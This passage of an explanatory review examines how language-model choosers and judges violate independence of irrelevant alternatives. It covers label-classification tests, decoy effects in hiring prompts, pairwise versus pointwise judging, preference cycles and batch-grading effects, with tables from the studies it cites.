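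For each text, A was the correct label and B was the wrong label that Jev rated highest when shown the whole list. The researchers measured the log-odds of A against B with only those two options, then with a third option, C, using five kinds of C. The table uses only texts where A and B each had a probability of at least 5%, and its shifts exclude run-to-run noise by the method described in the first section. The typical shift is a root mean square (the square root of the average squared shift), so moves in either direction add to it. The average shift counts moves towards A as positive and moves towards B as negative, so they can cancel out.

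| Added option C | Typical shift (nats) | Average shift (nats) | Top choice changed | Probability given to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A label from another subject | 0.20–0.23 | +0.05 | 5.6% | 0.1% |
| A random label from the same set | 0.20–0.21 | +0.03 | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| The label most similar to A | 0.26–0.31 | +0.01 | 5.3% | 1.0% |
| The label most similar to B | 0.24–0.32 | +0.10 | 5.4% | 1.3% |
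| A paraphrase of B | 0.43–0.52 | +0.36 | 14.7% | 10.4% |

The typical shifts cover the bank messages and the general requests, while the last two columns cover only the bank messages. Every kind of addition moved the odds by more than noise could, including news topics to which Jev gave almost no probability. When the researchers repeated an identical call, the top choice changed for only 1% of bank messages.

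For the first four kinds of addition, shifts in opposite directions partly cancel, so the average shift is much smaller than the typical one. Adding a news topic favoured the correct label for some texts and the wrong label for others. This helps explain why accuracy barely changed, from 85.5% with two options to between 85.3% and 86.1% with three. Measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the effect. But someone who sends customers to a human whenever the model's probability falls below 70% would notice it, because a shift of 0.3 nats turns 70% into about 63% or 76%.

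Rounding could account for part of the smaller shifts. Jev's probabilities come in steps of one percentage point, and when B has 5%, moving one point from A to B changes the log-odds by about 0.18 nats. But the typical shifts were about as large when Rajput and colleagues kept only texts where B had at least 10%, for which one step changes the log-odds much less. The wording of the option names doesn't explain the shifts, which were at least as large when the options had neutral names such as "Option 37" and the real labels appeared only in the descriptions.

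Adding up to 128 unrelated yes-or-no questions to the same call changed Jev's average probability of A by less than 0.0006. So that probability depends on the other options in the same question, not on the extra text.

### Which of Jev's shifts are mistakes

If C is similar to B, the similarity effect predicts that adding C will take probability from B and move the odds towards A. The attraction effect predicts the opposite. When a label similar to B was added, Jev's odds moved towards A by 0.10 nats, as similarity predicts. But similarity also predicts that a label similar to A will move the odds towards B. Such a label had no detectable effect when it came last in the list, and when it came first, the odds moved towards A by 0.10 nats.

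A sensible reader might also respond unequally, because adding a label can change what a similar label means. Suppose a customer is waiting for a new card, and the choice is between "lost card" and "card not arrived". Adding "stolen card" suggests that "lost card" has a narrower meaning, which makes that wrong label slightly less plausible. Adding "card delivery date" narrows the correct label, "card not arrived", but the message still fits it, so it needn't become less plausible relative to "lost card". Rajput and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and it can't fully account for the results, because the label similar to B had almost twice the effect at the top of the list as at the bottom, even though its meaning was the same in both places.

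Adding a news topic to the options doesn't change the meaning of any banking label. It probably gives Jev no useful information either, so those shifts of about 0.2 nats look like errors.

The paraphrase caused the largest shift, and it's also the easiest to defend. The table compares Jev's average probabilities with the two predictions from the previous section.

| | Correct label A | Wrong label B | Paraphrase of B |
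|---|---|---|---|
| Before the paraphrase | 66% | 34% | – |
| Measured after | 64% | 24% | 12% |
| Luce's rule | 49% | 26% | 26% |
| Treating the paraphrase as an exact copy | 66% | 17% | 17% |

The correct label kept nearly all its probability, as it should. The paraphrase took about a third of the probability it now shared with B, whereas an exact copy would have taken half. The log-odds of A over B rose by 0.365 nats, about half of the 0.69 expected with an exact copy. Unequal shares can be right, because one wording can fit a message better than another. In a quarter of cases, Jev rated the paraphrase above the original.

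The paraphrase also changed the top choice more often than the other additions did. Some of those changes were probably from B to its paraphrase, which is the same wrong answer in different words. The size of a shift is therefore a poor guide to whether it is a mistake. Jev's response to the paraphrase was roughly right, but a test that counted every departure from independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) as a failure would penalize it most for that response.

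### When the list gets long

Rajput and colleagues also extended the list to 255 options, keeping A and B in the first two places. The typical shift grew steadily each time the list doubled. With labels from unrelated subjects, it was 0.26 nats at four options, 0.68 at 32 and 1.02 at 255. When they added the remaining labels from the same set before any others, it reached 0.80. A shift of one nat turns a probability of 70% into 46% or 86%, depending on its direction.

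The added options don't act independently, though. If each of the 253 extra labels had contributed an independent random shift of 0.2 nats, the total would have been about 3.2 nats. Most labels in a long list must therefore have much less effect than the first one added, or their effects must partly cancel.

Adding unrelated labels shifted the choice away from the correct answer by an average of 0.31 nats at 255 options, and accuracy fell from 85.3% to 81.4%. Adding labels from the same set lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points. This is surprising because labels from the same set should be more plausible answers. A customer's message about a card gives no reason to consider "volcano", and a list full of such labels gives no information about which banking label is correct.

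For comparison, the researchers ran two small open models. Kev-4B scores each option separately and then divides each score by the total, so it follows Luce's rule by design. Qwen3.5-4B-Base gets the whole list in its prompt, and the researchers recorded the probability it gives to each option's name. The accuracy figures are for harder questions, on which A and B were both plausible.

| | Jev | Kev-4B | Qwen3.5-4B-Base |
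|---|---|---|---|
| Typical shift from one added option (nats) | 0.20–0.52 | 0.01–0.03 | 0.70–1.10 |
| Accuracy with 2 options | 72.9% | 74.7% | 54.9% |
| Accuracy with 255, unrelated labels added | 62.7% | 57.8% | 49.7% |
| Accuracy with 255, same-set labels added first | 67.8% | 59.2% | 51.0% |

Kev's odds hardly changed as the list grew, but its accuracy fell the most. Adding a paraphrase of the wrong label also took probability from the correct one, as Luce's rule predicts. Jev violated IIA but was more accurate on long lists. Stable odds therefore don't guarantee good answers, though the models differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't show that violating IIA made Jev more accurate. The Qwen model had neither stable odds nor Jev's accuracy on long lists, and with two options it was barely better than chance. Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option also keeps the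 scores stable, as a later section discusses.

In November 2026, Khan and colleagues reported a similar test of Laya, the small classifier whose final layers let the options influence one another. They measured the gap between the raw scores of the correct option and one randomly chosen wrong option as they added others to the list. In the released version, the gap grew by 0.24 to 0.54 nats each time the number of options doubled. In a version they had trained further, it grew by 0.80 to 2.07 nats. That version divides its scores by 5 before turning them into probabilities, so the final log-odds changed by only about 0.16 to 0.41 nats per doubling.

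Adding options strengthened Laya's correct answer against a given rival, whereas adding unrelated labels weakened Jev's. The choice of rival may partly explain the difference. Rajput and colleagues tracked the most tempting wrong label, while a random wrong option is usually easy to reject.

In the released version of Laya, the odds between two options also depend on the list for a simpler reason. The software divides the raw scores by a number that depends on the list's length: 1.91 for two options, 1.00 for six to ten, and 0.5 for more than ten. If the raw scores of two options differ by 4, the odds between them are about 8 to 1 in a list of two, 55 to 1 in a list of eight, and 3,000 to 1 in a list of twelve, even if the neural network produces the same raw scores each time. Developers use such divisors to make reported confidence match accuracy, but with twelve options Laya reported 95%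 confidence and was right 74% of the time.

The extra options changed Laya's choices less than its probabilities. Khan and colleagues predicted its accuracy on full lists by assuming it would be right whenever the correct option beat each rival in a separate two-option question. The predictions were within 5 points of the measured accuracy. But the probabilities implied by the two-option questions differed from the measured ones by 9 to 23 points on average.

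For 22–38% of the questions Laya got wrong with the full list, it chose the correct option in every two-option version that included it. Those errors violate alpha, because Laya picked a wrong option from the full list but rejected it when the only alternative was the correct one. The order of the options may explain some of these errors, since accuracy on two of the question sets was 6 to 8 points lower when the correct option came last than when it came first.

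### A weaker candidate for the job

None of Jev's added labels was a worse version of another label, so the test couldn't produce the attraction effect in its usual form. Valkanova and Yordanov tested for it directly. They told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in versions from 2023, to act as a fair recruiter and choose one candidate for a job that required two equally important qualifications. In the prompt for a nurse, the candidates had these years of experience:

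| | Clinical decision-making | Patient care |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 3 | 6 |
| Competitor | 6 | 3 |
| Decoy | 2 | 5 |

The decoy is worse than the target in both respects, but beats the competitor in patient care. The researchers measured how much more often the model chose the target when the decoy was available. An increase violates IIA and also regularity, the principle that adding an option should never make an existing one more likely. They averaged over all six orders of the candidates, reading GPT-3.5's probabilities directly and collecting 600 answers from GPT-4 in each condition.

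The decoy helped the target in all six jobs with GPT-3.5 and in five with GPT-4, where the effect was larger on average. The exception was the mechanical engineer job, where the qualifications were a degree and years of experience. When the researchers gave the decoy the same degree as the target, the effect appeared there too. The change could be extreme for particular candidate orders. In one order for the nurse job, GPT-4 almost never chose the target without the decoy and almost always chose it with one. Adding the decoy at the top of that list also moved the other two candidates down, so position may have contributed.

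Valkanova and Yordanov then tried decoys with every possible combination of qualifications. Decoys worse than the competitor helped the competitor, and decoys worse than both the target and the competitor had little effect. This is strong evidence for attraction, because general distraction by a third candidate wouldn't change direction with the decoy's qualifications. GPT-4 also showed the compromise effect. The target gained when the third candidate had 1 year of one qualification and 8 of the other, which left the target with the most balanced record.

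This behavior seems hard to defend in a recruiter. Howes and colleagues argue that a worse option can be a useful clue for someone who can't judge values exactly, but their argument doesn't fit well here because the prompt gives exact numbers and says that both qualifications matter equally. The target and the competitor are therefore tied at nine years each. The employer loses nothing by hiring either, but the competitor's chances now depend on whether somebody slightly weaker than the target also applied. The weaker application might even be the target's own, since, as Valkanova and Yordanov point out, an old CV left in a database can act as a decoy for the same person's new one.

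With GPT-3.5, the decoy's gender mattered too. Only the word "his" or "her" indicated gender, and the decoy helped the target mainly when their genders matched. For two jobs, a male decoy made a female target less likely to be chosen, which no argument about information or compromise justifies.

The researchers also added a long warning to the prompt. It explained the attraction effect, gave an example and recommended comparing candidates in pairs. On average, the warning made no significant difference. In GPT-4, it reduced or reversed the effect for two of the jobs but slightly strengthened it for the others.

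### Why one study found similarity and the other attraction

The results most likely differ because the added options were of different kinds. "Stolen card" resembles "lost card" but isn't a worse version of it, and it's the right answer for some messages, so it can take probability from "lost card". A nurse with 2 and 5 years of experience also resembles one with 3 and 6, but she is worse on both counts and shouldn't be hired instead. She therefore takes almost no probability from the better nurse, and any boost the better nurse gets from the comparison is easy to see.

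The hiring prompts suit the attraction effect in other ways too. The main candidates were designed to be equally good, and Farmer and colleagues found that the effect disappears in people when one of the main options is much better than the other. For four of the six jobs, the prompts described candidates entirely by numbers, as in the artificial examples that Frederick and colleagues criticised. The classification test, by contrast, had one correct label, and the labels had no attributes to compare.

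The models also differ, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are general text models that are now three years old, while Jev is built for choosing from lists. Rajput and colleagues leave tests of plainly worse options and compromise options to future work, so we don't yet know whether Jev would favour the better of two similar nurses. The existing results don't conflict, and there is no reason to expect every kind of added option to shift choices in the same direction.

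### Adding an option that is worse than both

In both studies the added option could be closer to one of the original options than to the other. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, from July 2026, removes most of that asymmetry. It gave 12 models a choice between investment portfolios described by their expected return and risk, then added a third portfolio with a lower return and a higher risk than either of the others. The models had to answer immediately with a single letter. The paper scored any change in the odds between the original portfolios as

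$$I = \frac{2}{1 + e^{|D|}},$$

where $D$ is the shift in log-odds and a score of 1 means no shift. Average scores ranged from 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.12 for Gemma 4 31B, which correspond to shifts of roughly 0.2 and 2.7 nats. GPT-4o scored 0.30 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.50.

The paper tested 12 models on six requirements of rational choice. Reflexivity, which requires two identical options to be equally likely to be chosen, scored lower than IIA in 11 of the models, although the paper calls IIA the weakest. Models fail the reflexivity test when they favour a letter or a position, so it measures an order effect rather than a set effect. Among the other five requirements, IIA had the lowest score in ten models.

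A model can score low without often changing its choice. A shift of 2.7 nats would reduce a probability of 60% to 9%, but would reduce 99.9% only to 98.5%. The models almost always ranked portfolios consistently across different pairs, and the paper concludes that the strength of their preferences is unstable but the order is mostly stable. The choice itself visibly changes only when two portfolios are almost equally attractive.

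The scores may also exaggerate the differences between models. For each unit of difference in estimated value between two portfolios, Gemma's log-odds changed by 1.48 nats and Llama's by only 0.04. If a third portfolio reduced every gap by the same percentage, Gemma would show a much larger shift in nats than Llama and get a much lower score. Consistent with this, the seven open models' IIA scores fall as their log-odds respond more strongly to value, with only one model out of order. For the commercial models that the paper measured by sampling answers, chance differences between samples would lower the scores further.

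These shifts are hard to justify, whatever their exact size. The prompt gives the return and risk of every portfolio, so a third one that is worse than both others adds no information about them. A person might still infer something about the adviser who offered it, as the man in Sen's story did about his host, but that wouldn't be a reason to prefer one of the original portfolios over the other.

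### Taking an option away

Removing an option can also change the order of the rest. In *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking*, Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024) asked five models to rank the four answers to each of 1,140 exam questions from best to worst, and then to rank them again with one answer missing. They scored how similar the order of the three remaining answers was in the two rankings, with 100 for an identical order. The models scored between 65 and 81 when the missing answer was wrong, and between 50 and 66 when it was correct.

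This difference could arise even if the correct answer has no special influence on how the models rank the others. Suppose a model always ranks the correct answer first and orders the three wrong ones at random each time. If we remove a wrong answer, the correct one stays first and the other two keep their order half the time. If we remove the correct answer, the three wrong ones keep their order only one time in six. The models may simply have no stable ranking of the wrong answers.

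Order effects also contributed, because removing an answer moves the ones below it up. When Zhao and colleagues showed the same models two answers at a time and then swapped their order, the models kept their preference in only 67–83% of cases.

Some reordering could be sensible. Suppose a question asks for the capital of Australia and the options are Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne and Hobart. With Canberra present, the other three are all wrong. If Canberra is missing, a reader may suspect that the question means something else, such as the largest city, and rank the rest by size. Removing a wrong answer gives much less reason to reinterpret the question, so any reordering that follows is harder to justify.

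The first section's survey question about family is a clearer case. *Measuring the Machine* gives it as an example of a pattern that recurred in tests of Google's models in 2022. Removing "not at all important" made "very important" less likely and "not very important" more likely.

If the lowest answer on a scale is removed, anyone who would have picked "not at all important" has to choose another answer, and "not very important" is the nearest. But the removal can only add to the remaining answers, because someone who considers family very important has no reason to stop saying so when an answer they would never have given is gone.

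## Comparing two answers versus scoring each alone

People often reverse their preference between two options when they see them together instead of separately, and psychologists have studied why since the 1990s. We might expect a model judge to be consistent, so that if it scores A above B when it reads them separately (pointwise judging), it also picks A when it reads them together (pairwise judging).

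### Why people change their minds when they see both

In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked 116 students how much they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger one, but among students who saw only one, offers were higher for the smaller. The gap between the separate offers wasn't conclusive by itself, but the reversal between the two conditions was clear.

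Most students don't know whether 20,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can tell that a torn cover is a defect. A student who sees only one dictionary has little to judge it by except its condition. A student who sees both can tell that one has twice as many entries, and starts to take that into account. In Hsee's terms, the cover is easy to evaluate, while the number of entries is hard to evaluate without a comparison.

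*Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) describes a direct test of this explanation. In the test, 202 students priced two CD players, one that held 5 discs and had 0.003% distortion, and another that held 20 discs and had 0.01% distortion. All the students knew that less distortion meant better sound. Some also learned that distortion in most players on the market ranges from 0.002% to 0.012%.

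| | 5 discs, better sound | 20 discs, worse sound |
|---|---|---|
| Range unknown, both players seen | $228 | $204 |
| Range unknown, one player seen | $212 | $256 |
| Range known, both players seen | $222 | $186 |
| Range known, one player seen | $222 | $177 |

Unless students were told the range of distortion levels, which player they offered more for depended on whether they saw both players or only one. Students who knew the range offered more for the better-sounding player either way. Seeing the second player had mattered because it gave students a rough idea of what counts as low distortion, and telling them the range worked just as well.

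Psychologists disagree about whether people judge options better together or separately. Hsee and colleagues think it usually helps to see both options, and some strong evidence supports this. In Hsee (1998), people who saw only one set of dinnerware valued a set of 24 intact pieces more highly than a set with the same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets preferred the larger one. SIPS's *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025) reports that a replication with 403 people again found that people preferred the lesser option when they evaluated the options separately, but found weaker evidence that the preference reversed when people saw both.

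But a comparison can also draw attention to differences that won't matter later. Hsee and colleagues give the example of two loudspeakers, an attractive one and an ugly one that sounds very slightly better. In the shop, a customer can hear the difference and may buy the ugly one. At home there is nothing to compare it with, so the customer no longer notices the better sound but still has to look at the speaker. Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, argue that people often mispredict their own experience in this way. FORRT's *Distinction Bias* describes a later replication with mixed results. People who compared scenarios did overestimate how much happier they would be if they sold 160 copies of a book rather than 80, but the effect didn't extend to scenarios that differed in kind.

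In *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* (2018), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein concludes that neither joint nor separate evaluation is reliable, and that the right one depends on the goal, such as making consumers better off or preventing discrimination. He rejects the idea that joint evaluation must be better because it provides more information.

Model judges could face both problems. If a prompt asks for a score out of ten without describing a seven, the judge lacks a reference point that a second answer could provide. But a second answer could also make the judge give too much weight to whatever differs most visibly between the two.

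### Rewriting an answer in a more confident tone

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested whether comparing answers makes judges more sensitive to style. They used MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with answers from six chatbots, and recorded which answer in each pair a judge preferred. Another model then rewrote the losing answer to be more assertive, more complex and wordy, or more polite and agreeable. They told it to change only the tone and to leave the facts, figures and even mistakes as they were. They counted a flip if the judge now preferred the rewritten answer.

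| Judge | Flips when scoring separately | Flips when comparing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.3% | 32.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.8% | 37.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.2% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 8.9% | 32.3% |

Comparisons flipped in about 35% of cases, and separate scores flipped in about 9%. The three styles had nearly the same effect, and the larger judges were no more resistant than the small ones.

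Some of these flips may be defensible, since a judge asked for the better answer can reasonably give credit for confident or courteous writing. The flip rate for scores could also be low just because the judge gives most answers similar scores. A judge that gave every answer six out of seven would never flip, but its scores wouldn't show which answers were better.

A second experiment addresses both points. Tripathi and colleagues told the judges to consider only whether an answer followed three formatting instructions, such as writing exactly three paragraphs, and used a program to check which answers did. When the noncompliant answer sounded more assertive, the two large judges got much worse at picking the compliant one in a comparison, particularly if the noncompliant answer had broken only one or two instructions. When they scored each answer separately, they ranked the compliant one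 higher about as often as before. So the judges could tell the answers apart by scoring them, and the assertive tone mainly affected their comparisons.

Comparison also seems to discourage judges from calling a tie. When both answers followed every instruction, separate scores were equal in 85–93% of cases, but judges comparing the answers declared a tie in only 2–7%, even though the prompt allowed it. When a judge picks between answers that are equal on the stated criterion, something else must decide the verdict, and tone is an obvious candidate.

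Small differences can have a large effect on a win rate, the share of comparisons that a model wins. Suppose two chatbots give equally accurate answers, but one always sounds more confident. A judge with a slight but consistent preference for confidence might score that chatbot 7.1 on average and the other 7.0, yet prefer the confident one in every comparison. Its win rate would be 100%, because a win rate measures how consistently the judge prefers a chatbot, not how strongly. When Tripathi and colleagues made the answers of the three lowest-ranked chatbots more assertive, those chatbots rose considerably in a ranking based on comparisons, while a ranking based on scores changed less.

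Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, had already argued that comparing two answers magnifies judges' known biases toward length and an authoritative tone. They used 319 adversarial pairs, in which one answer follows the instruction and the other looks impressive but doesn't, and 1,131 human verdicts on ordinary MT-Bench pairs. The table shows how often each judge agreed with people.

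| Judge | Adversarial: scored separately | Adversarial: compared | Ordinary: scored separately | Ordinary: compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 52% | 36% | 52% | 61% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 68% | 62% | 67% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 78% | 55% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 86% | 52% | 69% |

Random guessing would get half the adversarial pairs right, so GPT-3.5's 36% means that the more impressive answer misled it. Comparing the answers instead of scoring each alone lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points for GPT-3.5 but only 2 for GPT-4o. That is some reason to expect current judges, which are far stronger, to lose less accuracy on pairs like these. The pairs vary in many ways at once, so the result is evidence of a general weakness for superficially attractive answers, but it doesn't isolate the effect of length or authority.

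On ordinary pairs, comparing two answers matched people's judgments more often than scoring each alone, by 5 to 17 points. Part of that advantage may come from ties in the scores. Jeong and colleagues used whole-number scores for the ordinary pairs, and these tie more often than the finely graded scores they used for the adversarial pairs.

### How often separate scores tie

In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) measured how well whole-number scores separate good answers from bad ones. They took 5,000 prompts, each with one answer GPT-4 had preferred and one it had rejected, and had 12 judge models score each answer separately. The table shows results for two of the judges on a five-point and a ten-point scale, with ties calculated from the published agreement rates.

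| Judge | Scale | Preferred answer scored higher | Tie | Rejected answer scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 70B | 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

The ten-point scale halved InternLM's ties without making its scores more informative. With ties broken by coin toss, InternLM agrees with GPT-4 about 51% of the time on either scale, while Llama's agreement rises from 71% to 75% with the ten-point scale. GPT-4's preferences aren't always right, so these figures measure agreement, not accuracy.

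Many scores were also near the top of the scale. Some judges gave even the rejected answers an average of 7 to 8 out of 10, perhaps because most answers look good when there is nothing better to compare them with. The scores weren't stable either. When each judge scored the same answer ten times with some randomness in its output, the most consistent judges gave their most common score 70–80% of the time, and the least consistent 40–50%. Because the scores of preferred and rejected answers were so close, a one-point change can easily reverse their order.

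Given these results, the high tie rates that Tripathi and colleagues found are evidence of good judgement only if their judges also give different scores to answers that differ in compliance. The judges were right to give equal scores to equally compliant answers, but a judge that gives most answers an eight would do the same without checking them.

Ties can come from rounding as well as from a failure to see a difference. Before it writes a score, a model gives each possible number a probability, and we can use the average

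$$s = \sum_{k=1}^{10} k \, p(k)$$

instead of the single number it writes. A judge that gives 60% to seven and 40% to eight has a score of 7.4. If it gives another answer 80% and 20%, that answer gets 7.2, although the most probable score is seven for both. Girrbach and colleagues found that these averages usually matched or beat ten-point scores at identifying the preferred answer, by up to 5 percentage points on average across benchmarks. They also don't change from run to run in the way that sampled scores do. The method worked poorly for some judges whose probabilities were unreliable.

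### When the verdicts form a cycle

Another advantage of scoring each answer separately is that the scores always rank the answers, though some may tie. Comparisons can fail to produce a ranking, because a judge can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

A simple rule can produce such a cycle. Suppose three answers have these marks out of three:

| | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
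| A | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

A judge that picks the answer with the better mark on more criteria will prefer A to B for accuracy and brevity, B to C for accuracy and clarity, and C to A for clarity and brevity. These preferences form a cycle because the judge considers only which answer is ahead on each criterion and ignores the size of the lead. Adding up each answer's marks would give a three-way tie.

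Every cycle like this violates alpha, because whichever answer the judge picks from all three loses to one of the others when the judge sees only those two.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how often this happens on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks chatbots by having a judge compare their answers. They chose four groups of three chatbots and looked for cycles among the three answers to each instruction. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, cycles occurred on 4.0–8.5% of instructions, most often when the three chatbots were about equally good. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was 21–23% in every group. That is not much below the 25% expected from tossing a coin for each of the three comparisons, since two of the eight possible results are cycles. Tripathi and colleagues found rates of 10.8% and 7.6% for two Llama 3 judges on another dataset.

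Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, report a much higher figure, 68% for Qwen2.5-Max, but they count more than cycles of preferences. They measure the share of answers that belong to any group linked in a loop by preferences and ties, and they treat a pair as tied whenever the verdict changes with the order in which the answers are shown. If A beats B and both tie with C, all three answers count, even though the preferences don't form a cycle. A judge that can't detect small differences would often produce this pattern.

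#### Why the baseline matters

To save money, AlpacaEval compares every chatbot with the same baseline opponent and ranks them by win rate. This assumes that a chatbot's record against one opponent predicts how it would do against the others. In one example from Xu and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo had a 50% win rate against GPT-4o, and GPT-4o had a 68% win rate against Claude 3 Opus. If the assumption held, GPT-4-Turbo would also have had a 68% win rate against Claude 3 Opus, but it had 72%. The two models therefore tie when GPT-4o is the baseline, but GPT-4-Turbo ranks higher when Claude 3 Opus is.

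Xu and colleagues ranked 20 chatbots 20 times, using a different one as the baseline each time. Only 20% of the chatbots kept the same rank in all 20 lists, and two lists agreed on 61% of the ranks on average. Many of the changes could be small, since a swap between two neighbours changes both their ranks. The researchers found no cycles in the overall comparisons between chatbots, because the few cyclical verdicts on single instructions had little effect on the averages.

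A ranking can depend on the baseline even if the judge is consistent. Suppose one chatbot gives excellent answers half the time and poor ones the other half, while another always gives decent answers. Against a baseline slightly worse than decent, the steady chatbot wins every comparison and the erratic one wins half. Against a baseline slightly better than decent, the erratic one still wins half, but the steady one wins none. The order reverses even though the judge ranks the individual answers the same way both times. The unstable rankings are therefore a problem for leaderboards, but cycles may not be the only cause. Having every chatbot face every other makes the ranking depend less on one opponent, but it has a drawback that a later section considers.

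Asking a judge to rank all the answers in a single prompt would rule out cycles, but the ranking of two answers could then depend on a third. Tripathi and colleagues had two Llama 3 models rank answers A and B alongside a third answer, then replaced the third with a different one. When A and B came first in the prompt, their relative ranking reversed in 7.1% of cases for the larger model and 10.5% for the smaller one. When the third answer came first, the rates rose to 13.5% and 17.0%.

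### What averaging over both orders can hide

Some cycles come from the order in which the answers are shown rather than their content. Xu and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo judge three answers in pairs, and swapping the order changed at least one of the three verdicts on more than 96% of instructions. GPT-4-Turbo was much more consistent, but some of its cycles remained even where order made no difference.

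The usual correction is to have the judge compare the answers in both orders and average the results. For GPT-4-Turbo, this produced 17–44% fewer cycles than putting the answers in a random order. Asking the judge to reason before its verdict reduced its preference for one position but led to more cycles, and so did allowing it to declare a tie.

Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, warn that the average can hide a judge that ignores the options. A model that always replies "B" chooses each option exactly half the time across the two orders, the same average as a model that compares them carefully and rates them equally.

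They tested nine models on 18 dilemmas about values, such as trade-offs at work, asking each one 40 times with the options in both orders. Claude Opus 4.8, run through a command-line client, mostly gave the same letter in both orders on 11 of the 18 dilemmas, and DeepSeek V4 Flash did so on all 18. With reasoning enabled, each did so on only 4. An indifferent model would do this on about a third of dilemmas by chance, so the results with reasoning don't suggest that either model favors a particular letter.

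The same arithmetic applies to a pairwise judge, although the study didn't involve judging answers. Each time the judge picks by position alone, averaging the two orders gives each chatbot half a win, which pulls their win rates towards 50% and makes them look more alike than they are. An evaluator can detect this by keeping the verdicts for the two orders separate and reporting how often the judge picked the same position both times.

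Tripathi and colleagues averaged the judge's probabilities from both orders before deciding which answer it preferred. If position largely determined those probabilities, the average would be close to even, and a slight change in tone could reverse the preference. Some of the 35% that flipped because of tone may therefore have been near-ties both before and after the change.

### What a second answer contributes

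A comparison adds information when the second answer reveals something about the first that the judge didn't know. For example, one answer about a medicine might mention a dangerous interaction that the other leaves out. A judge scoring the incomplete answer alone might miss the omission, and should lower the score after noticing it. The second answer may also show how good an answer to a hard question can be, as the second CD player did for distortion.

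The CD experiment suggests a way to check whether this explains a particular verdict. Suppose a judge puts A above B when scoring each alone, but prefers B in a comparison because B mentions the interaction. We can add to the scoring prompt that a good answer should mention the interaction, then have the judge score each answer alone again. If B now scores above A, the comparison had supplied a missing fact. If A still scores higher, the comparison probably changed how much weight the judge gave to things it could already assess, although a coarse scale might hide a small improvement.

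There is evidence that missing information isn't always the problem. Jeong and colleagues asked a judge to describe the strengths and weaknesses of both answers before choosing, then read 100 of its explanations for wrong verdicts. In 64, the judge had correctly described the worse answer's flaws but picked it anyway. A model's written reasons don't always reflect what determines its verdict, but the judge could identify the flaws in these cases. This is why some methods have the judge assess each answer separately before comparing them, as a later section describes.

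A change of emphasis can be reasonable. If a user asks which of two equally accurate letters to send, the judge can choose by tone. Choosing by tone is a mistake when the user has asked about something else, such as the format, or when the judge has already noticed a difference in accuracy and gives tone more weight.

Most users see only one reply to a question, so they gain little from a slight difference in elegance that is noticeable only side by side. A judge that compares answers may give that difference too much weight. But a wrong dose in a medical answer can hurt users whether or not they ever see a better answer. Comparison is therefore most useful for finding errors that neither the judge nor the reader would notice in a single answer, and least useful for choosing between styles that readers would like equally well.

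## How other material in the prompt changes a grade

A judge comparing two answers has to let each affect its view of the other. Grading one answer against a fixed standard requires no comparison, but prompts for this task often include other people's work, the judge's own earlier verdicts, a score from a previous round, or the discussion that led to the answer.

### One student's answer in three batches

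Xie and Alanwar give an example from a collection of school science answers. The question asks how an organism's range of tolerance relates to its optimum condition, and the reference answer is that the optimum lies within the range. One student wrote "His optimum condition is in his range of tolerance", which a human grader marked correct. Qwen3-4B also marked it correct when grading it alone. When it graded the answer in a batch of 25 in one prompt, the grade depended on the batch.

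| How the model saw the answer | Verdict | Probability of that verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | Correct | 97% |
| Batch A, 14th of 25 | Partially correct | 100% |
| Batch B, 15th of 25 | Partially correct | 85% |
| Batch C, 8th of 25 | Correct | 100% |

Renaming the items' labels or rewording the instruction did not change the verdict in batch A. The other students' answers did affect the model's verdict, even though the prompt included the sentence "Each answer is graded on its own."

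Xie and Alanwar call the property that fails here separability. Let the context $c$ of item $i$ consist of its slot in the prompt, the other items in the batch, and their order, and let $Y_i(c)$ be the grade it receives. The grader is separable if

$$Y_i(c) = Y_i(c') \quad \text{for every item } i \text{ and all its contexts } c \text{ and } c'.$$

When a model grades a batch of students, there is no reason for one student's grade to fall because another student's answer is in the prompt, since they could all deserve full marks. This standard is stricter than independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which allows a new option to take probability from the others because the probabilities must add up to 100%.

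### How many decisions change

The experiment covered three tasks with 2,000 items each: rating the harm in social-media comments, grading short science answers, and guessing how many stars a reviewer had given. Five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters graded every item alone and in batches of 25, with the items randomly divided into batches three times. Xie and Alanwar counted a decision as changed if the grade crossed a threshold they had set in advance, such as the one between "correct" and anything lower. The table shows the results for the science answers.

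| Model | Instruction reworded | Same batch, new order | New random batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4.7% | 12.0% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.6% | 11.5% | 12.1% |
| Gemma-4 | 4.2% | 10.2% | 10.8% |
| Granite | 8.4% | 20.6% | 21.9% |
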